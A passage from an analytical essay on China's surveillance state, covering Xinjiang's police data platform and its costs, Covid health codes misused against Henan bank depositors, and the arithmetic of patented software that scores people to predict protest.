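Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, expects AI agents, drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to take over much of this work. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), he accepts Pei's description of the system up to now. He says it has been able to collect and analyze information but has needed people to act on it.

Weber's case is strongest for AI agents, meaning software that can carry out decisions. An agent could cancel a petitioner's train ticket or block payments for transport, so nobody would have to wait at the station to stop them. This needs no robot, and blocking one more person would cost almost nothing. But it works only on journeys that need a booking or an electronic payment, so a petitioner with cash could still get a lift from a friend. Weber's fullest example, in which agents confine protesters to their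 neighbourhoods and then re-educate them, is hypothetical. The computer maker Lenovo has introduced a system of cooperating agents in the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan, but people there still set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

Robots are much further from replacing grid workers. In March 2025 police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which can recognise faces. Weber acknowledges that robots do not yet check on key individuals in person, are not allowed to arrest anyone and cannot calm people who are angry. He also agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. In August 2026 People's Daily showed humanoid robots directing traffic in Handan and helping visitors at a government service hall in Xinjiang. Robots may later use force, but that would not settle a dispute or help officials learn what neighbours are saying.

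Machines might also miss trouble from people who are on no list. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Weber writes that officials had weeks to watch the rides with cameras and drones but were still surprised by their size, and abruptly banned them that November.

Cost is another obstacle to Weber's forecast. Most local governments pay grid workers between 2,000 and 4,000 yuan a month, so a robot that made home visits would have to be very cheap to buy and maintain to save money.

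## Mass surveillance and police recruitment in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, has about 24 million people, of whom 13 million are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In most of the country, police and local officials watch roughly one per cent of the population most closely, but in Xinjiang they set out to collect data on everyone. No police force could watch 24 million people by eye, so automation should save more labour there than anywhere else in China.

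The campaign followed 2009 riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, and later attacks by Uyghur militants in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi. China declared a "war on terror" in 2014. Surveillance and policing expanded much faster from 2016, when Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet as Xinjiang's Party secretary.

### What the platform collected

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system that combines information about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the phone app that connects officials to the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a version of the app from November 2017, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. Neither organisation logged in to the app or connected to the platform's servers, so the report shows the app's instructions to officials but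 not how many people the platform flagged or how often it was wrong.

The platform drew on cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Officials typed in other details, such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform linked all of this to the person's identity card number. The app listed 36 types of person as problematic and 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

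CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, had announced a big-data program to predict terrorism, but Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules. One rule was to investigate if the person driving a car was not its registered owner. The app also treated lawful habits as suspicious, such as avoiding the front door or rarely talking to neighbours, so it was bound to flag many harmless people.

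### What officials did by hand

Each time the platform flagged someone, it could send an official an "investigative mission". The official visited or questioned the person, filled in a form and decided whether the police should investigate further.

| What the platform detected | What the official had to do |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Find the reason, such as new appliances, renovation or farm work |
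| A phone, identity card or car that had disappeared from the data | Find out where it was and why |
| Someone other than the owner buying petrol for a car | Establish how the driver came to have the car |
| A person who had been abroad "too long" | Question the person or the family, and record contacts abroad |
| A person whose relative had a new phone number | Ask about the number, and record the person's vehicles, bank accounts and family members |

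Some of this work resulted from gaps in the state's own records. The platform's data evidently did not always show whether the state was holding a missing person. When an identity card disappeared from the data, the possible explanations on the form included criminal detention and "political education", the official name for what happened in the internment camps.

The missions could also multiply, because the platform treated relatives of flagged people as suspects. If each investigation leads to an average of r more, and r is below 1, then n initial flags lead to n / (1 − r) investigations in total. With r = 0.5, 1,000 flags lead to 2,000 investigations. Nobody outside the system knows the real value of r, but treating a relative's new phone number as suspicious must raise it.

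Officials found the pace exhausting. One lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Officials who failed to meet the campaign's demands, especially those from ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves.

The app logged an officer's position with each report and scored officials on their tasks, so supervisors could check on them and visits were harder to skip. It did not ensure that the reports were accurate. Officials could later be blamed for clearing a suspect, while passing the name to the police was safe. The one-vote veto gives officials elsewhere the same incentive, but the consequences for the people reported were much worse in Xinjiang.

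### The growth in police and spending

Adrian Zenz, a researcher based in Germany, assembled the region's official security budgets in China Brief's *China’s Domestic Security Spending*.

| Year | Xinjiang's security spending (billion yuan) | Per resident (yuan) | Average of all provinces, per resident (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.45 | – | – |
| 2016 | 30.05 | 1,255 | 672 |
| 2017 | 57.95 | 2,417 | 763 |

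The 93 per cent rise in 2017 came in the first full year of Chen's programme. Much of the increase probably went on buildings. China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, also by Zenz, found that spending on security-related construction rose by nearly 20 billion yuan, or 213 per cent, that year. Spending on prisons doubled, and spending on detention centres quadrupled in counties with large minority populations.

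If all the construction money came from the security budget, about 8 billion yuan of the 2017 increase was left for other spending. That would have paid for 100,000 recruits, assuming each cost 80,000 yuan in wages and equipment. If some of the construction money came from other budgets, more was left for staff.

Many of the recruits were assistant police. In 2012, Xinjiang committed to a scheme in which one regular officer leads up to three assistants in each village, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State*. Assistants work on contracts and in theory have no power to enforce the law. Under Chen, the region also built a dense network of street-corner "convenience police stations", an idea he brought from Tibet. These stations needed staff as well as equipment.

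Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, studied official notices for assistant police jobs, which show how many people the government wanted but not how many it hired and kept. These jobs usually pay badly, but Xinjiang offered high salaries and asked for little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. Zenz and Leibold regard the hiring as a stability policy in itself, since it gave Uyghurs a wage and a role in policing other Uyghurs. If they are right, the government has little reason to automate the jobs.

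The police budget also leaves out a large part of the workforce. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households and report on them. From October 2016, officials had to stay regularly in the homes of Muslim families. If all 200,000 served at once, Xinjiang had one visitor for every 120 residents, compared with one worker for about 1,000 residents in a typical grid elsewhere.

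Their employers presumably kept paying their salaries while their teaching or administrative work went undone. According to China Leadership Monitor, neighbourhood and village committees decided who went to the camps, and police from other provinces came to help. The security budget therefore understates the increase in labour.

### What happened after 2017

Zenz's series stops in 2017, but figures on security spending in each province continue to 2022. In that year Xinjiang, like Beijing and Tibet, still spent more per resident than other provinces. Average spending per resident in these three regions was more than three times that in the rest of China and about 1,840 yuan higher, which implies an average of no more than 2,760 yuan. In 2017 the three regions' average was between about 2,400 and 2,600 yuan, depending on whether it is weighted by population.

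Average spending per resident in the three regions therefore rose by at most 17 per cent in five years, roughly in line with the national security budget. This suggests that Xinjiang's surge ended. Spending in Xinjiang could even have fallen substantially if spending in Beijing and Tibet rose.

The Xinjiang Department of Finance's *关于2025年自治区预算执行情况和2026年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026) gives total spending of 661.8 billion yuan in 2025 but no figure for public security. The ten items it lists add up to about 503 billion, and the remaining 159 billion includes public security, administration, housing and debt interest. The security budget could therefore have halved or doubled since 2017 without the report showing it.

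The Xinjiang Public Security Department, the regional police headquarters, reported total income of about 1.58 billion yuan for 2025 in its published accounts, *2025年度部门决算公开说明*. That figure excludes the budgets of city and county police. The department withheld even its functions and structure from the document.

The finance department expects spending needs for "social stability" to grow and says they will be hard to reduce. It says the same about staff outside the permanent public payroll. That category is wider than the assistant police, and a finance department has reasons to stress its burdens when it presents a budget. Still, eight years after the surveillance system was built, the officials who pay for it do not describe its costs as falling.

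### A one-off investment?

The early years clearly support the view that surveillance technology creates work for people, but they could also have been the expensive start of a system that later runs cheaply. Officials need to record some data, such as a person's height, only once. Xinjiang also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and most of this stays valid for life. Once an official has entered a car's plate and colour, cameras can probably follow it without further help. Human Rights Watch doubted that officials could keep up so many investigations and expected the authorities to automate some of the data collection.

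Confirming this would require evidence that fewer people were needed to carry out the same number of checks, and no public figures show that. A fall in spending after 2017 would not be enough. If construction spending had dropped back to its 2016 level and nothing else had changed, total security spending would have fallen by a third, from 58 billion to about 38 billion yuan, without software replacing any officers.

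Detention and fear could also have reduced police work. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* supports estimates that China had interned one to two million Uyghurs and other minority people by the late 2010s, equal to 8 to 15 per cent of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. Detentions probably peaked in 2018 and 2019. Police don't have to look for people already in a camp, although guarding them takes staff.

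Technology and fear worked together in the case of Alim, a former resident who told Human Rights Watch his story under a changed name. A week after he left a detention centre, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station and advised him to avoid public places. After a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home and stopped going to internet cafés with his friend. The first alarm took up several officers' time, but by the end he was confining himself without taking up police time. The alarms were effective because he knew what could happen to him in custody.

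The platform and the camps expanded at almost the same time, so regional totals cannot separate their effects. Potter and Wang (2022), in *Securitization and Repression in Xinjiang*, compared violence with security spending and found that repression was not systematically followed by more Uyghur violence. They also judged the increases in spending excessive and inefficient, especially in the long run. If so, Xinjiang could have cut its security budget by ending measures that were never necessary.

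Tight budgets are a less convincing explanation for any cuts. Transfers from Beijing to Xinjiang fell by 8.5 per cent in 2024, but the region attributes this mainly to one-off payments that had raised the 2023 total, including money for Covid-19 control. The region describes its finances as tight, but its total spending rose by an average of 3.6 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, and its own revenue by 12.5 per cent a year.

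The Xinjiang Department of Finance credits revenue growth partly to a "dividend" from social stability. This is close to an official claim that the security campaign has paid for itself. But at least some of the growth appears to have another cause. By the department's own figures, tax revenue rose by 7.3 per cent in 2025, while other revenue rose by 15 per cent, mainly from sales and leases of state resources and assets.

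### The Ethnic Unity Law

The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress has since given officials more to enforce. China's legislature adopted it on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to a legal analysis by JPTI. It makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Wei (2026) reports in *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation* that Beijing says the law will build a sense of national community, while the European Union and the United States have criticised it.

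Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that only AI can realistically supply the labour for a law this broad. They expect AI to detect and delete forbidden content, learn minority languages well enough to police them, and produce approved material and intelligence on people. Article 31 of the law requires the deletion and reporting of forbidden content. Article 52 directs local governments to strengthen the identification, early warning and handling of ethnic risks.

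The argument is strongest for online content. No office could employ enough readers of Uyghur, Kazakh, Tibetan and Mongolian to check every post and message, but software can check them cheaply once it works well in those languages. It may not do so yet. Commercial models that Lopez tested still wrote hate speech when he asked for it in Kazakh or Mongolian. This is only indirect evidence about policing, because a model that writes hate speech on request might still be able to detect it, and the police may have better tools than the public. Lopez and Ottinger also report that the state has made progress with language data that has not reached commercial models.

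The argument is weaker for the rules on schools and families. Software can't scan what a parent tells a child at home unless a phone in the room records it. In Xinjiang, the people most likely to overhear are the officials who stay in Muslim homes. Schools need Mandarin-speaking teachers and people to check what they teach. In 2025, Xinjiang allocated 19.2 billion yuan to spreading Mandarin and to the arts and cultural heritage, equal to a third of its total security spending in 2017.

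Article 52 also covers the stages where the platform needed people. Software can give the early warning, but in 2017 officials still had to visit the household and decide what to do. Better models could save officials some time by writing the questions and sorting the answers. But if the models also find ten times as many suspicious remarks, officials will have more visits to make unless the authorities ignore most of the warnings.

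Even if Lopez and Ottinger are right that people alone could never enforce the law, AI would not be reducing the security bill, because the state would never have hired the millions of readers and listeners needed to do the software's work. The technology would let the state police something it previously did not, as with the hours of camera footage that nobody used to watch.

### What Xinjiang can tell us about the rest of China

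Human Rights Watch says the basic designs of Xinjiang's surveillance systems resemble those that police elsewhere in China were planning and using, and the division of neighbourhoods into grids started in Beijing. Police in any province who connect more databases to simple rules will get more alerts, and someone has to follow them up. This part of Xinjiang's experience probably applies widely, although newer software may filter alerts better than the 2017 version did.

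The Xinjiang authorities' response to the alerts is harder to generalise from. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*, which uses the name many Uyghurs prefer for the region, notes that police there have aims generally not seen elsewhere in China. They treated ordinary religious practice and foreign contacts as signs of danger across whole ethnic groups. If police in Guangdong treated every worker with unpaid wages as dangerous, they would have to detain people the local economy needs, with far less support from the Han majority.

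Money is another obstacle. Transfers from Beijing equalled 60 per cent of Xinjiang's spending in 2025. China can subsidise one region with less than 2 per cent of its population at that rate, but not every region. Spending 2,417 yuan per resident across the whole country, as Xinjiang did in 2017, would cost about 3.4 trillion yuan a year, more than twice the national security budget for 2025 and about 12 per cent of all government spending. Home visits on Xinjiang's scale would take nearly 12 million officials, while the latest national count recorded 4.5 million grid workers.

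These costs reflect the prices and software of 2017. Later cities can buy a working system without paying for its early mistakes, and language models may take over some of the questioning that officials once did at the door. But the rest of China could reach Xinjiang's level of control affordably only if software replaced most of the visiting officials and assistant police, and Xinjiang's authorities have published nothing to show that it has done so there.

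## Health codes and the officials who controlled them

In 2020 automated checks on a whole population, previously found only in Xinjiang, became normal across China. The health code was a coloured QR code on a person's phone that showed whether they could enter a building, board a train or leave home. It was used to enforce zero-Covid, the policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Much of the software followed simple rules, so the health code is weak evidence of how well AI can judge people. It is more useful for studying who gains power when officials can confine someone by changing one database entry, and how many workers such a system still needs.

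### Data, colours and rules

The first health codes appeared in February 2020 in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, where the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent are based. According to Cong's *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, Alibaba built its version in four days, and within weeks more than 200 cities were said to have similar programs. Residents opened the code inside Alipay or WeChat, which most of them already used for payments and messages.

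Health code users entered their name, identity card number, address, health and recent travel. The program combined this with data from transport systems, telecom companies and hospitals. People also had to scan a QR code at the entrance to many buildings and stations, and these scans recorded where they had been. According to Thornton's *Grid Meets Web*, local government departments supplied much of the rest of the data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated.

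| Colour | Meaning | Restriction | Way back to green under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low risk | None | – |
| Yellow | Moderate risk | One week of quarantine | Seven days of reporting normal health |
| Red | High risk | Two weeks of quarantine | Fourteen days of reporting normal health |

Later, people with a yellow or red code also needed several negative laboratory (PCR) tests for the virus. No law clearly required anyone to use the app, but by early 2022 people needed it to enter offices, stations, shops, malls and taxis (Medical Xpress, 2022).

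The national government published standards for the codes in April 2020, but local governments could change the rules that set the colours, add their own data and see the results. Suzhou, for example, had the software mark its 8 million migrant workers as "provisionally safe", a status the city could easily withdraw. Many cities refused to recognise each other's codes, and some people needed six. A data official in Hangzhou said that local departments were unwilling to share their data because the data gave them power.

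Getting a code's colour changed depended on reaching the right person. *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) describes how Jing, a visitor to Changsha, got a yellow code in October 2022 for supposedly crossing paths with an infected person at a quarantine hotel she had never been near. The helpline, the district disease control centre and the neighbourhood office each sent her elsewhere. A neighbourhood worker told her that many departments could give a yellow code but the office could not cancel one. The next day the same worker submitted her complaint to the district, and the code turned green within seconds.

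### The Henan bank depositors

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped online withdrawals, saying they were upgrading their systems. The South China Morning Post put the frozen deposits at 40 billion yuan, including those at a bank in neighbouring Anhui. More than 400,000 customers were affected, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *Chinese Former Banking Regulator Gets Suspended Death Sentence* (2025). Police later said a criminal gang had taken over the banks and transferred money illegally.

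Depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May. When more of them set out for the city in June, their health codes turned red. Some scanned the QR code at the station exit in Zhengzhou and could not leave. Others were still at home in other provinces. One woman in Zhengzhou told reporters that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

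Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, of whom 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan and 871 were outside the province. According to the official account in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided at the city's epidemic command centre to give depositors red codes. Feng was also executive deputy head of Zhengzhou's political-legal commission, the Party body that oversees stability maintenance in the city. They had Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, carry out the decision with Yang Yaohuan, a manager at the city's big-data company.

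Stopping petitioners with red codes took far fewer people than Changsha used in 2011, when it put 17 escorts on a bus with 11 petitioners. At that ratio, sending home the 446 depositors who had reached Henan would have taken about 690 escorts. Five people arranged the red codes, which also stopped many of the other 871 depositors from setting out. Guards still had to turn people away at stations and doors, but they were already there to enforce the Covid rules.

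The scheme came to light because other travellers who made the same trip kept their green codes, and depositors complained online and to reporters. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* credits two Chinese news outlets, Yicai and Southern Metropolis Daily, with publicising the story. State media then joined the criticism. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, warned that such misuse would damage public support for Covid control.

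The authorities announced an investigation on 17 June and published the results five days later. Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, Chen a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang a demerit each.

### Records without oversight

The software left investigators much more evidence of what the officials had done than hired guards left when they forced petitioners into a van. The exact count of 1,317 people, broken down by location, suggests that investigators could draw on the system's own records.

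But the records alone did not expose the officials. Nothing in the official account suggests that their superiors noticed the changes before the depositors complained. Beijing also had an unusually strong reason to welcome this complaint, because people who distrusted the health code might stop using it. Officials who misuse a database that matters less to the central government may face less risk.

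The investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers, and treated the affair as a breach of Covid rules, although the targets were people trying to recover their savings.

Three weeks later it seemed to happen again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) quotes depositors in several provinces whose codes had turned red although they had not left their home cities. One said the Shenzhen authorities had quarantined him. The Zhengzhou data bureau blamed a system upgrade the night before. A faulty upgrade could have restored the red codes from June, but about 400 depositors reportedly planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day, so deliberate misuse is at least as likely.

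Several thousand depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. Right after the protest, the provincial regulator announced the first repayments, for customers with up to 50,000 yuan, Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported. By 13 August, regulators had advanced 18 billion yuan to customers of the banks, according to Global Times. The repayments taught the depositors that protest works, which is the lesson the Tsinghua sociologists had warned about.

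Some depositors waited much longer for their money. In January 2023 about 1,300 still had 13 billion yuan frozen, an average of 10 million each, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan's Embattled Village Banks Start Repaying Big Depositors* (2023). Many had opened their accounts in person, and the authorities suspected some of taking illegally high interest, which those interviewed denied. In 2025 a court gave Liu Zhangjun, a former national banking regulator, a suspended death sentence for taking more than 187 million yuan in bribes in a case tied to the scandal. His job had been to prevent such losses, but he had been taking bribes since 1998. Better control over the depositors' movements did not address this corruption.

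### The people who made it work

The health code replaced some clerical work. Before it, neighbourhood staff issued paper passes, interviewed residents and wrote down their travel histories. Software could do much of this in seconds, but someone at the door still had to act on each person's colour code.

Liu (2021) interviewed 38 users of the health code in spring 2020 for *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*. One was a neighbourhood worker whose housing estate had no outer wall. She had to put up iron fences to create an entrance where she could check codes, and extra staff then had to patrol because residents kept breaking or jumping the fences. Elsewhere, staff went door to door to explain the app. Some cities put a worker on every bus and in every metro car to make sure passengers scanned.

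Liu's interviews show that the guards who checked health codes had a lot of discretion. Passengers showed old screenshots of green codes, restaurants scanned one guest in a group, and some guards waved through neighbours they knew. A film director who had travelled to more than ten cities told Liu that the code was useless in 95 per cent of the places he visited. Other guards were stricter than the software. One man with a green code still had to stay at home for another two weeks because he came from the province where the pandemic began. Liu's interviewees were mostly young, however, and enforcement later became tighter.

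Testing needed even more people. Asia Business Daily's *The Communist Party's 'White Soldiers'... Zero COVID and the Unemployment Shock* reports that major cities set up at least one test site for every 2,000 to 3,000 residents. At that rate, a city of 10 million would need 3,300 to 5,000 sites and, with five workers at each, 17,000 to 25,000 people, not counting laboratory staff. Nationally, millions of medical workers, technicians, temporary staff and guards worked in mass testing. Michigan Public (2022) reported that agencies also recruited migrant workers who had lost hours in factories, restaurants and construction.

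The code probably increased the demand for tests. In October 2022 Shenzhen's Bao'an district required a negative result from the previous 24 hours to enter a restaurant or shop. An app can check the date of each person's last test at almost no cost, so such a rule is practical for millions of people. Each test still needs someone to take the swab and a laboratory to analyse it.

### What local governments paid

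At least 20 provinces reported spending a combined total of at least 352 billion yuan on Covid control in 2022 (Reuters 2023), equal to almost a quarter of what the whole country spent on public security that year. Guangdong's Covid spending more than doubled while the health code was in use, from 30.3 billion yuan in 2020 to 45.4 billion in 2021 and 71.1 billion in 2022 (Caixin 2023).

These sums include vaccines and subsidies for medical staff, so they don't measure the cost of automated control alone. More infectious variants of the virus also explain much of the increase. The sums seem to omit some large costs, too. South China Morning Post's *How zero-Covid was a costly lesson for China’s local governments* notes that the city of Guangzhou built 16 makeshift hospitals with nearly 40,000 beds. No published figure isolates the cost of the software, which was probably small compared with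 the cost of testing and quarantine.

The code's benefits to the country may still have outweighed its costs. Xiao (2021), in *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic*, compared 322 cities that introduced it at different times and found that it reduced infections and helped the economy recover. He estimated that it prevented an economic loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP, or roughly 500 billion yuan. But almost every city had a code by the end of March 2020, so the comparison covers only the first weeks and does not show whether the code was worth its costs in 2022, when the virus spread much faster.

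### From daily tests to the White Paper protests

By autumn 2022 local officials were under strong pressure to prevent any outbreak before a Party congress in October. People's Daily warned them against relaxing, and those who seemed lax faced punishment. As under the one-vote veto, missing a case was riskier for them than confining healthy people. This encouraged a low threshold for yellow and red codes. Someone must also choose a threshold for software that predicts protest.

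Tao and colleagues describe the effect in one Shenzhen neighbourhood. One of them was tested at eight in the evening and had a negative result by two in the morning, but her code turned yellow at four. When she queued for another test, almost every household had someone with a yellow code. The tester guessed that the district government simply did not want people to go out.

Anger also grew over lockdowns and the deaths and hardship they caused. On 13 October a man hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing to demand elections, an end to lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown measures were partly to blame. Thousands of people then protested in several cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper protests their name. According to Weber, they are thought to have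 been the largest anti-government protests since 1989.

The tactic that Zhengzhou used in June would have been little help against them. Zhengzhou's officials could change the depositors' codes in advance because they had a list of names. No such list existed of people who would mourn strangers killed in Urumqi, and the largest protests took place in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire.

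On 7 December, 13 days after the fire, the government announced its broadest easing of Covid rules. China reopened its borders on 8 January. The state news agency Xinhua explained that the virus had become hard to eliminate and that the social costs of controlling it were rising (Zhang and Woo, 2023). Local governments were also losing income from land sales. The protests probably hastened a change that was already hard to avoid because of the virus and the cost of controlling it, though the leadership has not published its deliberations.

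### The code or the policy?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, blame automated control for much of the unrest. They argue that rigid cut-offs sent healthy people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal, and that the Henan case showed officials could change health codes for their own convenience. In their view, these grievances built up until people protested in the streets. Weber instead blames the policy and the incompetence of the state that ran it.

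Public opinion in 2020 supports Weber's view. Thornton cites a survey of nearly 6,000 people that year in which more than 90 per cent expressed high confidence in the health code. People may answer such surveys cautiously, but most of Liu's interviewees also worried that checks were too lax rather than too strict. The code used the same three colours in 2022, but by then the virus spread faster, the lockdowns had gone on for years, and daily tests had become routine in some cities.

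Protest was largest in Shanghai, which also fits this explanation because the city had gone through a long lockdown that spring. A government can lock people in with only fences and guards. In early 2020, local authorities blocked roads and confined whole districts without health codes. They adopted the codes partly so that healthy people could return to work, and for a time the codes may have reduced grievances.

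But the code also caused grievances that zero-Covid did not require, such as when officials confined bank depositors or kept Jing at home because of a wrong location record. Automatic checks made it easier to demand more tests and prolong the restrictions. The policy was still the main cause of the unrest, but the code let officials apply it more strictly than paper passes would have.

### After the restrictions ended

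The state was better at finding protesters afterwards than at keeping them from gathering. Participants in Beijing and other cities told foreign reporters that police had traced them through phone location data. Police also stopped people in the street to check their phones for foreign messaging apps. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the authorities detained or pressured some participants while lifting the Covid rules. Tracing protesters through their phones took officers' time, but much less than searching for people with no digital trail would have.

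The number of "big whites", the workers in white protective suits who ran tests and enforced lockdowns, fell by 80 per cent after 7 December, according to Asia Business Daily. Most of these jobs had depended on the zero-Covid policy, so ending it saved far more labour than the software had.

Parts of the digital system remained after the jobs ended. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi publicly deleted a billion pieces of health code data, with an outside auditor watching, but Thornton found that few places did the same. Shanghai kept almost all the other functions of the app that had contained its health code. Guangdong had already introduced a "residence code" that links a person's identity number and address and gives access to libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton warns that local officials could use it to bar people on their watch lists from public places.

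## Software that scores people and predicts protest

A health code turned red when a person's data crossed a fixed cut-off. Chinese police colleges, universities and companies have since proposed similar software for unrest, which would score how likely a person is to cause trouble or a crowd is to become a protest. If it worked, it could save a lot of money, because settling a dispute in a village costs far less than bringing a petitioner back from Beijing. But very few people cause the trouble the authorities fear, so even with a small error rate, officials would go after many harmless people.

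### What the patents describe

Three of the designs that China Media Project collected show how much the proposals differ.

| Proposal | Inputs | What counts as a risk | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Police Academy, December 2025 | Cameras, sound sensors and official reports | An abnormal build-up of people | Early warning of a "potential mass incident" |
| Southwestern University of Political Science and Law, Chongqing | Cameras and noise sensors in places where citizens meet officials, and "life observations" about petitioners | Signs of strong emotion; more than three inflammatory posts in a month; over a year without steady work; no social security; homelessness; seven days or more without going out | Warning to the police |
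| Guizhou Normal University, August 2025 | Reports on a person's character, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences" | A criminal record, drug abuse, serious mental illness or tense family relationships | Danger level of a person, and prediction of "social governance incidents" |

Unlike the other two systems, which assess people, the Fujian system monitors places. It would also use the video and sound recordings of any incident it missed to improve. The Guizhou patent doesn't specify how to measure exposure to negative cultural influences.

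Other designs would monitor more people. A state-owned laboratory in Henan wants to combine social media, government records and video to track "focus groups" that include migrant workers and people on parole. A China Telecom subsidiary in Zhejiang would use mobile phone locations to forecast social risks.

An applicant can patent a design without building it, and China Media Project leaves open whether the authorities will fully deploy these systems. The systems the authorities are known to have used are simpler. Xinjiang's police platform ran largely on if-then rules, and Hong Kong's new software matches faces to photographs. The patents are therefore good evidence of what Chinese institutions would like to predict, but not of their ability to predict it.

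### The calibration dilemma

Someone has to decide how high the software's score must be before the police act. With a lower threshold, the police catch more real opponents but also flag more innocent people (false positives). A higher threshold has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that rulers cannot escape it, because false positives cause anger and waste police time, while missed opponents are free to organise.

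They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening controls around sensitive dates and loosening them after a backlash. Their main example is the end of zero-Covid, but this is weak support because that change had other causes too. They also cite a national registry in which large internet platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. The registry shows that the central government cares how companies tune their software, but it covers platforms rather than police databases.

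The statistical part of their argument is stronger. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a city of a million people, if the system is equally accurate for threats and for everyone else, the numbers are:

real threats = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

threats found = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent people flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

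The system flags 99 per cent of threats, yet only about one in 102 of the people it flags is a threat. Threats are so rare that the 1 per cent of innocent people it wrongly flags far outnumber the threats it catches.

If two officials each spent two hours on every flagged person, including travel, the interview and the report, the 10,098 alerts would take about 40,400 hours. That is a year's work for 22 people at 1,800 hours each, and a city of a million could staff that. At the same rate, following up one scan of the whole country would take about 31,000 people a year, which is also manageable for a state with about 2 million uniformed police.

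The workload grows if the police repeat the scan. Monthly scans would need about 377,000 people if officials investigated every alert afresh. If the software flagged the same harmless people each time, officials could clear them once and ignore later alerts. If its errors were random, it would flag about 11 per cent of harmless residents at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Real errors would probably fall between these cases, since a person's criminal record stays the same but their mood and movements change.

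The workload also depends heavily on whether officials dare to take names off the list. The system would flag about one per cent of the population, and Pei warned that adding that many people to the watch lists could overwhelm the watchers. Under the one-vote veto, officials have good reason to keep watching and revisiting people they found harmless on the first visit, when they should have closed the case.

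### How much better software would help

Taken literally, Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that more powerful AI cannot solve this problem is wrong. They argue that no amount of computing changes the arithmetic of rare events. The table uses the same city, with 100 threats and four hours of work per alert.

| System | Threats found | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Staff hours |
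|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 40,400 |
| 99.9% accurate | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 4,400 |
| 99.99% accurate | 100 | 100 | 50% | 800 |
| 99% accurate, with a second automated check that is 95% accurate | 94 | 500 | 16% | 2,400 |

At 99.99 per cent accuracy, half the alerts are real and one official could handle them all in under six months. False alarms stop outnumbering real ones once the error rate falls to about the base rate, which here is one in 10,000. Rarer threats require more accurate software. In another example, Anastasopoulos and Lian suppose that only ten people in a million are dangerous. A system with 99.99 per cent accuracy would then flag 100 innocent people to find those ten.

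The result in the last row of the table requires no such breakthrough. A language model could read the file behind each alert and discard the weak ones, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a home visit. In the example, this cuts the work by 94 per cent but misses five more threats. The calculation assumes that the language model and the program that raised the alerts make unrelated mistakes. If both treat a year without work as a warning sign, the model will confirm many of the program's errors. The model helps most when it uses different information, such as a record showing that the person has been ill.

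Police can also limit the work by ranking people instead of setting a fixed threshold. A force with time for 500 visits would visit the 500 people with the highest scores. That makes the workload predictable, but the police still miss any threat further down the list.

Police also don't need to visit someone after every alert. Software could follow a flagged person's phone at almost no cost, and someone who never learns of it has no new grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to cause a backlash, but most people would react only to something they can see, such as a police officer at the door or a cancelled train ticket. A patient security service could therefore tolerate many false positives, though local officials, who face the veto, are less likely to be that patient.

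### Why such accuracy may be out of reach

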